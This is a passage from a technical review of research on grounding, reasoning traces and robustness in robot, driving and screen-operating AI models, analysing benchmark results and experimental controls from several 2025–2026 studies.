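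The test also lacks two basic controls: a harmless edit and repeated runs on the original image. Foutter and colleagues present the test as a rough signal, since none of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training. All their tests score planned paths, so no car had to deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake.

### Choosing the action that fits the plan

A second approach leaves the model unchanged and selects among its actions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, observed that a robot model often wrote the right plan and then did something else, such as picking up cream cheese instead of soup. Their method works as follows:

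1. The model writes which parts of the task are done and what comes next.
2. It generates ten possible action sequences for that next part.
3. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. GPT-4o compares images of the predicted outcome with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The tests extend LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The average success rates, in percent, come from 50 trials of each task:

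| Test | Model without written plans | Model with written plans | Written plans and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Rephrased instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 16 | 38 | 53 |

(The individual results for familiar tasks with written plans average 91, not 89.) Steering added 6 to 8 points on familiar tasks, 7 to 10 on the three milder changes, 15 on new combinations and 20 with a new background and camera angle. These are the clearest gains in unfamiliar scenes among these experiments.

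Written plans helped mainly with rephrased instructions, where they raised success by 13 points. They didn't help with the new background and camera angle, where seeing matters most. When objects were added or replaced, nearly all of the apparent gain came from one task, putting two coffee pots on a stove, where success rose from 4% to 68%. On the other nine tasks, both models averaged about 93%.

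The method enforces agreement between the plan and the robot's actions. GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the task and images of the predicted outcome, but it is instructed to judge whether the robot achieved the next part of the plan, not whether the plan suits the scene. If the model plans as if the soup were already in the basket when it isn't, a sequence that picks up the butter should still pass. This was a minor problem in the tests because the model's plans were usually right. With the smallest training set, they were correct on all the familiar tasks.

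The size of the gain also depends on ideal conditions. The simulator that predicted the outcomes was also the test environment, and the task continued from the end of the approved attempt. In effect, the robot could try a movement up to ten times and undo the failures. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in that model or copy would hurt its performance.

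Even so, ten attempts helped less than they might have. If the robot could repeat each whole task ten times with a new background and camera angle, with independent attempts and a perfect judge, a task with a 24% success rate would succeed with probability 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or 94%. The same calculation gives an average of 76% across all ten tasks, but the measured result is 45%. Probably the attempts fail for a shared reason, such as misjudging distances from the new angle, or GPT-4o approves some failures. Selection can't help when the model produces no good option, which may be why steering didn't help with new combinations when the model had trained on the smallest dataset (16% with steering and 18% without).

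The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing actions that agree with the plan. GPT-4o rejects clumsy grips as well as wrong objects, so some of the gain comes from retrying failed movements. Wu and colleagues compared their method with another way of selecting actions, but the other method used a model without written plans. A closer control would keep the planning model and have GPT-4o judge progress on the original instruction without seeing the plan.

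### Must the robot write its reasoning down?

Writing a reasoning trace before each action slows a robot down, and an error in the trace can carry over into the movement. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) examines which kinds of reasoning help and whether the robot needs to write out its reasoning during the task. The study uses 978,743 annotated robot trajectories, about 2,600 hours of data.

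The researchers first trained a model to write selected kinds of reasoning before acting. The table shows the change in its success rate, in percentage points, on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with several kinds of unfamiliar task. The baselines without written reasoning were 19.0% with training on the benchmark alone and 25.2% with additional pretraining on automatically annotated robot data:

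| Content of the reasoning | Benchmark only | With pretraining | With pretraining and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of the task | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Boxes around visible objects | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Next movement, in words | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| All the kinds tested | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

"Dropout" means that the reasoning was missing from half the training examples, so the model also learned to act without it.

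Boxes around objects are visual grounding in the narrow, older sense, and on their own they didn't help. Even boxes taken from the simulator, which should be nearly exact, lowered success slightly, and the less accurate ones in the pretraining data did more harm. The gripper's future path is also a statement about positions in the image, but it describes what the robot should do next. The useful reasoning was the kind that bore on the movement. (The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of about a point mean little.)

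The final model, ERVLA, trains on complete traces with dropout and then acts without writing anything. In a version without reasoning in its training, success on VLABench was lower on every type of task:

| Type of task | Without reasoning in training | With reasoning in training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 52.6 | 69.7 |
| New object categories | 34.8 | 47.0 |
| Common-sense knowledge | 38.8 | 44.0 |
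| Complex instructions | 44.2 | 58.0 |
| New textures | 34.0 | 47.4 |

Training on reasoning improves performance in unfamiliar settings, but it improves performance in familiar ones by about the same proportion, so the model does not become more robust relative to its overall ability. The average over the four unfamiliar types rises from 38.0% to 49.1%, while the drop from familiar tasks grows from 14.7 to 20.6 points. The share of familiar-task performance that the model retains barely changes, from 0.72 to 0.70.

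On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes and instructions of LIBERO, adding reasoning to training raised the success rate from 70.8% to 86.9%. By far the largest gain (32 points) came when the robot's starting state changed, and the smallest (9 points) came when the camera changed. If the main benefit were better use of the image, one might expect a larger gain when the camera changed.

These results show that a robot can benefit from reasoning it never writes out during the task, but not that writing it out would be worse. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* reports that older models that write out their reasoning before acting do far worse on LIBERO-Plus, but those models also differ in size, training data and how they produce movements. A fair test would run ERVLA with and without written reasoning.

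Other studies also separate the benefit of training on reasoning from the use of reasoning during the task. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) introduces reasoning dropout, which removes a random number of reasoning steps from each training example and then turns reasoning off in the test. In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) trained models that can either write their thoughts or act directly. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026), training on useful reasoning traces improved robot models even when they wrote none in the test. When they did write, short traces led to more success than traces that covered every topic. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses descriptions of each phase of a movement to train the model, then removes the component that processed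 them.

Such designs leave little or nothing for a grounding check to examine. A robot that writes no text makes no visual claims, so it has no step grounding rate, however well it uses its camera. A robot can also write text that doesn't guide its movement. In *TacitVLA* (2026), the model writes notes for memory tasks while it is moving, but the part that produces the action doesn't read the note being written, so the notes can be grounded without being faithful.

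### Low fidelity and fragile paths in one model

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested Alpamayo-R1 without training or steering it. They ran it on 100 driving clips, three times each with different random seeds, and reported that its reasoning had a fidelity of only 42.5% and that 97.7% of its paths changed when they degraded the image. Neither figure supports the conclusion that poor grounding makes the driving fragile.

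The 42.5% is the average of two scores. The first, entity fidelity (35.3%), compares the road users named in the trace with automatic labels of what was nearby:

entity fidelity = (entities both named and present) / (entities named or relevant).

If a trace correctly mentions the car ahead but leaves out a parked car and a person on the pavement, it scores 1/3 without making a false claim. Most of the shortfall probably comes from such omissions, because Mayumu and colleagues report a hallucination rate of only 8.9%. They count any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side as relevant, which can include people the driver has no reason to mention. The "94 missed pedestrians" are 94 of 282 runs, and several of these runs may involve the same person.

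The second score, action fidelity (49.6%), tests whether the planned path carries out the stated action. A trace with the stated action "stop" passes only if the car ends the path moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, so a car still braking fails. The paper gives separate rates for some actions: 100% for keeping the lane and for nudging sideways, 69.0% for slowing down and 62.1% for stopping. All four are above the average, so other actions, or traces in which the keyword search found no action, must have scored much lower. The 42.5% therefore combines how well the plan agrees with the image, counting omissions, and how well the action agrees with the plan.

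The researchers blurred the front camera's image and covered a tenth of it, and the planned path changed in 259 of 265 valid runs (97.7%). The paper doesn't report how large a difference counted as a change, or how often the path changes when the model runs again on the clear image. Alpamayo-R1's output is partly random, and its reasoning varied between seeds in 88 of the 100 clips. Judging by the published spread, two paths planned from the same degraded image differed by about 1.4 to 2 metres on average. If the threshold for a change was low, nearly every path would count as changed even on the clear image.

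In 221 of these runs, the reasoning changed along with the path, which the paper classifies as "faithful". The same runs therefore count towards both fragility and faithfulness. In another 38 runs, the path changed but the text stayed the same. Mayumu and colleagues call these silent failures, but these runs also need to be compared with repeated runs on the clear image.

The paper's formal definition of faithfulness has a similar problem. It requires the reasoning to add no information about the path once the image is known. A model whose text has no connection to its driving would meet this requirement, while a model that sometimes writes "overtake" and sometimes "wait" for the same image, and then does what it wrote, would fail it.

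In the study's one direct comparison of fidelity and driving, runs with a fidelity of at least 0.5 had an average path error of 1.69 metres, compared with 2.28 metres for the others. But a crowded junction has more objects to leave out and is also harder to drive through, so it can lower fidelity and increase the error without one causing the other.

No such comparison is possible for fragility as the paper measures it, because only 6 of the 265 paths counted as stable, which leaves almost no variation for fidelity to explain. The researchers could learn more from the same runs by recording how many metres each path moved and subtracting the movement between repeated runs on the clear image. They could then check whether low-fidelity runs moved further in scenes with similar traffic. Any relationship would still be only a correlation within one model. To test causation, they would have to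 improve the model's descriptions, for example by training, and blur the images again.

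## Does training for grounded steps help agents that operate screens?

Developers have trained screen agents to describe the screen before each action, and to back out when the screen doesn't support the planned action. Both kinds of training might make the agents' steps better grounded, and both raised scores, mostly on tasks from the same datasets as the training examples. Whether the gains would carry over to other screens depends partly on how those screens differ from the ones in training.

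### What can be unfamiliar about a screen

The hotel booking from the first section could become unfamiliar in several ways:

| What changes | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The app or website | Another booking site hides the flexible rate in a menu | Work out how the new site is organized |
| The layout or appearance | Continue moves to the top left, or the page has a dark theme | Find the button by its label |
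| An interruption | A cookie notice covers both rate buttons | Notice it and close it |
| The evidence | The page offers no free cancellation, or the instruction names a different hotel | Go back or stop |

Reading the screen accurately helps in all four cases, but it may not be enough on a new site. An agent can read every label correctly and still not know which menu to open.

In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) keep the tasks the same and change only the app. Their benchmark, AnyAppBench, takes 11 apps from AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, and adds 41 others that do the same jobs. For example, an agent might have to set an alarm for 6 pm in several clock apps, and a program checks each time whether the alarm exists. Eleven agents succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the added ones, a drop of 11.4 points and a retention of 0.71.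 Developers rarely disclose what their models trained on, so some agents may already be familiar with the added apps. Some of the added apps may also be harder to use.

The results of one agent, UI Voyager-4B, do suggest that it had learned particular tasks in particular apps. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of the tasks taken from AndroidWorld but only 23.2% of newly written ones, although the two sets were about equally hard for the 13 agents in the full comparison. When the app changed, its completion rate fell by 25.3 points on the AndroidWorld tasks and 4.1 points on the new ones.

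Strong agents tended to lose the most points. On the AndroidWorld tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.1% to 52.1%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 20.7% to 17.7%. Among the eight models in Rahman and colleagues' study, the stronger ones lost less. A grounding score that only tracked ability would therefore be associated with smaller drops in their study and larger drops here.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle changed layouts and interruptions. It has 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups, slow loading, controls that respond oddly and misleading labels. The researchers add these to saved websites and phone apps without changing the task, then run each agent three times with the disturbance and three times without. The disturbances reduced the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once by 13.8% to 78.6%, relative to its undisturbed share. Six of the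 seven agents used GPT-5.5, so much of that range probably comes from the software around the model. Runs end after ten steps, so an agent that reads a pop-up correctly and closes it may still run out of steps.

Other tests cover narrower changes:

- *OpenApps* (2025) gives the same apps eight variations in content and appearance. In more than 10,000 runs with seven agents, average success depended on the variation.
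- *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) interrupts live Android tasks with permission dialogs, battery warnings and update prompts, and reports substantial losses.
- *GUI-Robust* (2025) covers seven kinds of anomaly in recorded tasks. It accepts only one sequence of actions per task, so it can't credit an agent that recovers in another way.
- *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes screen states that the agent never gets to observe, so missing them isn't a grounding error.
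- *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) keeps the task and the app but changes the user's data, and with it what the app displays.

None of these tests moves the same task from one website to another, as AnyAppBench does with apps.

### Training agents to observe first

The training method in Jin and colleagues' HalluClear uses a fixed format called OODA, for observe, orient, decide and act. On a shopping page, the agent first writes down what it sees, such as a used item at $209.00. It then compares this offer with those it found earlier, decides to add the item to the cart, and clicks. Finally, it checks the click against its decision and summarizes the step for later use.

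The agents first imitated 3,000 examples with traces written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-MAX. Reinforcement learning on another 6,000 examples followed, with the reward

r = F₁ + F₂ + T × (1 + w × D).

F₁ is 1 if the response has all the required parts, and F₂ is 1 if observing, orienting and deciding appear in order. T is 1 if the type of action matches the recorded one, and D is 1 if its details, such as the position of a click, match too. The weight w is 1 for clicks and 0.5 for typing.

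A correct click can earn 4 points, 2 of them for the format, whether or not the agent's description of the screen is true. An agent that misreads £94 as £84 but clicks the recorded button still earns all 4. The formula therefore encourages the agent to describe the screen, but rewards accuracy only when it leads to the recorded action.

Jin and colleagues also trained each model without the OODA traces, as a control for the extra data. Each cell gives the score before training, after training without OODA, and after training with it, in percent:

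| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2, clicks | 77.2 / 83.9 / 86.6 | 81.9 / 84.9 / 88.7 | 86.6 / 85.6 / 88.4 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, clicks | 22.6 / 18.9 / 31.3 | 38.5 / 40.9 / 43.6 | 43.8 / 40.5 / 48.8 |
| AndroidControl, with step instructions | 60.9 / 80.5 / 87.5 | 72.7 / 79.0 / 87.5 | 66.9 / 81.8 / 88.8 |
| AndroidControl, goal only | 47.2 / 63.0 / 66.7 | 57.2 / 66.2 / 68.2 | 54.0 / 63.0 / 69.4 |
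| GUI-Odyssey, with step instructions | 69.3 / 71.7 / 77.7 | 62.2 / 76.1 / 79.6 | 75.9 / 78.5 / 83.1 |
| GUI-Odyssey, goal only | 47.6 / 51.4 / 54.0 | 49.0 / 58.6 / 58.8 | 63.2 / 60.4 / 63.3 |
| Hallucination rate (Gemini 3 Flash as judge) | 57.5 / 35.8 / 25.0 | 54.5 / 30.9 / 21.3 | 41.3 / 30.0 / 21.7 |

### More data, better perception or better reasoning?

AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey are datasets of recorded phone tasks, and each supplied a third of the training examples. The action tests use separate portions of the same datasets, so they are in-distribution. By contrast, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses GUI-Odyssey as an out-of-distribution test for a model trained only on AndroidControl and another dataset, AITZ.

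ScreenSpot-Pro, which covers specialized software, is the closest thing here to an out-of-distribution test. None of the 9,000 training examples came from it, although the models may have seen similar software in earlier training. It tests only single clicks, so it can't show whether an agent would complete a task in that software.

Extra data explains much of the improvement on familiar tasks. Training without OODA accounts for 58% to 71% of the fall in hallucination rates, and for about three quarters of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain on AndroidControl with step instructions. But the best evidence that the OODA traces did more than add examples comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, where training without them made two of the three models worse and training with them improved all three.

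The cause could still be something other than better grounding, because the OODA traces contain descriptions and reasoning from a stronger model, which may have taught the agents about interfaces in general. The wrong-screenshot control suggested by the work on visual question answering would help separate these explanations. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, and the contribution of each stage varies. With OODA traces, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ScreenSpot-Pro score by 13.0 points but GUI-Owl-7B's by only 0.3.

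Better perception can't explain all of the gains either. On AndroidControl with only the goal given, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's click accuracy barely changed (71.7% to 71.8%), but its share of correct steps rose 15 points because it chose the right type of action more often. That may reflect both better planning and learning what the dataset's annotators preferred, because the automatic score accepts only the recorded action, even if another would work as well.

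The fall in hallucination rates is also weaker evidence than it appears that the agents describe screens more accurately. The judges ignore false statements too minor to affect the decision, so the rate can fall because actions improve while descriptions stay the same. And if the researchers chose the test pool's error-prone queries because the original agents had failed on them, any retrained agent would probably do better on those queries, even if it made as many mistakes elsewhere. Comparing training with and without OODA largely avoids this selection problem, and the rate falls by 8 to 11 points in that comparison.

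### Training agents to back out

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful step by two conditions. The response must be based on the current screen and instruction, which is close to grounding, and the action must follow from the written reasoning, which is a behavioural form of faithfulness. When evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent should go back, return to the home screen or end the task.

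To teach this, the researchers altered recorded steps to make "traps". In one, the instruction is to install Microsoft Outlook, but the Install button is missing from the page. An ordinary agent clicks where the button would be, while the trained one presses Back. In another, the instruction switches to creating a Spotify playlist while a news app is open, and the right response is to press Home. The training set has 4,000 ordinary steps and 1,947 traps, and the test set has 954 ordinary steps and 677 traps.

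Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, first imitates examples and then trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each screen, GRPO samples a group of responses, here eight, and gives each an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Clicks can earn partial credit for landing near the target, so their rewards vary. Pressing Back is usually just right or wrong. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no signal. During ordinary GRPO training, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%.

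The guided advantage estimator adds two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, to every group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight responses, if all the real rewards are 1, the mean becomes 0.9, so each reward is 0.1 above it and training reinforces every response. If all eight are 0, each is 0.1 below the mean and training discourages every response. The estimator also replaces the standard deviation σ with σᵖ, where p is above 1 when the rewards are similar, which strengthens the training signal, and below 1 when they differ widely, which weakens it.

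The reward weights matching the reference action at 0.85 and consistency between the trace and the action, as judged by keyword rules, at 0.15. As in HalluClear, no term checks the description itself. But because the right action on a trap depends on what is missing or contradictory, an agent can't earn the reward on both traps and ordinary steps by habit alone.

The results show how much each part of the training contributed, with the share of correct steps in percent:

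| Training | Traps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 60.4 |
| Full method, but no traps in the data | 16.8 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 35.5 | 65.8 |
| Imitation only | 71.2 | 60.6 |
| Both stages, with ordinary GRPO | 78.3 | 64.4 |
| Both stages, with the new estimator | 80.2 | 65.6 |
| The same, but rewarded only for consistency | 77.4 | 5.7 |

Nearly all the improvement on traps depends on having traps in the training data. The new estimator adds 1.9 points, or about 13 of the 677 test steps. The agent also improves on ordinary steps, but the version trained without traps scores 1.5 points higher on those steps.

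Training raised the agent's success on traps with altered screens from 5.1% to 83.5%. On traps with altered instructions, the untrained model already chose the right type of action 75.1% of the time, but got the whole action right only 28.3% of the time. Training raised the share of fully correct actions to 69.1%, so some of the gain on these traps came from learning which button to press.

### Is the agent grounded or just cautious?

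The last row of the table shows that a useless agent can score well on traps. Every trap in the dataset has a system button, Back or Home, as its answer. The version rewarded only for consistency chose the right type of action on 98% of traps but only 6% of ordinary steps, so it had evidently learned to press a system button almost everywhere. Its trap score was still within 3 points of the full method's.

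Hu and colleagues report that training with the full method cut the share of traps on which the agent failed to back out from 57.8% to 8.9%. The agent backed out unnecessarily on 5.2% of ordinary cases, about the same as before training, so it can tell most traps from ordinary cases and did not simply learn to give up more often.

The model may have learned to recognize signs of editing in the altered screens rather than the missing evidence. The researchers tried to prevent this by using both masks and inpainting and by removing implausible edits by hand. Making similar edits to irrelevant parts of ordinary screens would be a stronger control.

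Performance on a different dataset is less encouraging. Each cell gives the share of correct steps before and after training, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Traps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITZ | AndroidControl | 16.8 → 51.7 | 61.5 → 50.7 |
| AndroidControl | AITZ | 7.5 → 76.7 | 53.3 → 35.1 |

Hu and colleagues call the method transferable because the second stage improves on the first in both directions. But ordinary performance is 11 and 18 points lower than the untrained model's. The agent may be backing out too often on unfamiliar screens, or it may have adopted the first dataset's conventions.

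Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common traps are. If t is the share of steps that are traps, training on AITZ raises the overall success rate on AndroidControl only if

35.0 × t > 10.9 × (1 − t),

which means that t must exceed about 24%. In the other direction, the threshold is about 21%. Ordinary phone use probably contains fewer traps than that. Caution could still be worth the cost where a wrong click is expensive, such as when confirming a payment.

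### Grounding and success in new apps

Neither training study tests its agents on whole tasks in apps chosen to be unfamiliar. *GUI-Xplore* (2025) tests on unseen apps and reports a 10% improvement over earlier methods, but its agent has a recorded exploration video of each app. The video gives the agent more information about the app without requiring it to make better use of the current screen.

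AnyAppBench offers a rough experiment on grounding in the narrow sense of locating elements. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.1 planned the actions while a specialized model, UI-Venus-Ground-72B, chose where to click. Each cell gives success in the original apps and then in the new ones, in percent:

| Planner | Who locates the element | Tasks from AndroidWorld | Newly written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
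| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The planner | 81.1 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | UI-Venus | 73.8 → 61.0 | 82.0 → 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | The planner | 60.4 → 41.8 | 66.6 → 47.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | UI-Venus | 66.2 → 50.6 | 70.4 → 48.6 |

Averaged over the two sets of tasks, the specialized model raised success in new apps by about 2 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.1, success in the original apps rose by the same amount, so the gap between original and new apps didn't change. For Gemini, success in the original apps fell by 2 points, which narrowed the gap slightly, but the gain in new apps came entirely from the AndroidWorld tasks. Success varies so much from app to app that differences of this size mean little.

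Giving agents a better plan didn't close the gap either. Tran and colleagues gave five agents a list of sub-goals written without reference to any app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five app categories and fell by 3.5 in the other five. In the first group, the gap between original and new apps appeared to widen, from 14.9 to 18.8 points, though the uncertainty is large. The researchers suggest that sub-goals specify what to do but not where to find the controls.

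The researchers also had two models label the cause of each failure in half of the categories. Gemini labeled most failures as planning errors, while Qwen chose grounding and execution more often. Gemini's labels matched the human ones in only 45% of cases, and Qwen's in 36%. The labels are too unreliable to show how much of the performance loss in new apps comes from poor grounding.

Some of the gains from training may still reflect better grounding. HalluClear's results on ScreenSpot-Pro and the trained phone agent's ability to tell traps from ordinary steps are both consistent with that. But neither study measured what share of the agent's visual claims were true before and after training. None of the studies in this section reports both step grounding and success in unfamiliar apps or websites for the same agents, and such a study may not exist yet. Combining the published results doesn't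 provide that comparison, because HalluClear and AnyAppBench share only one agent, GUI-Owl-7B.
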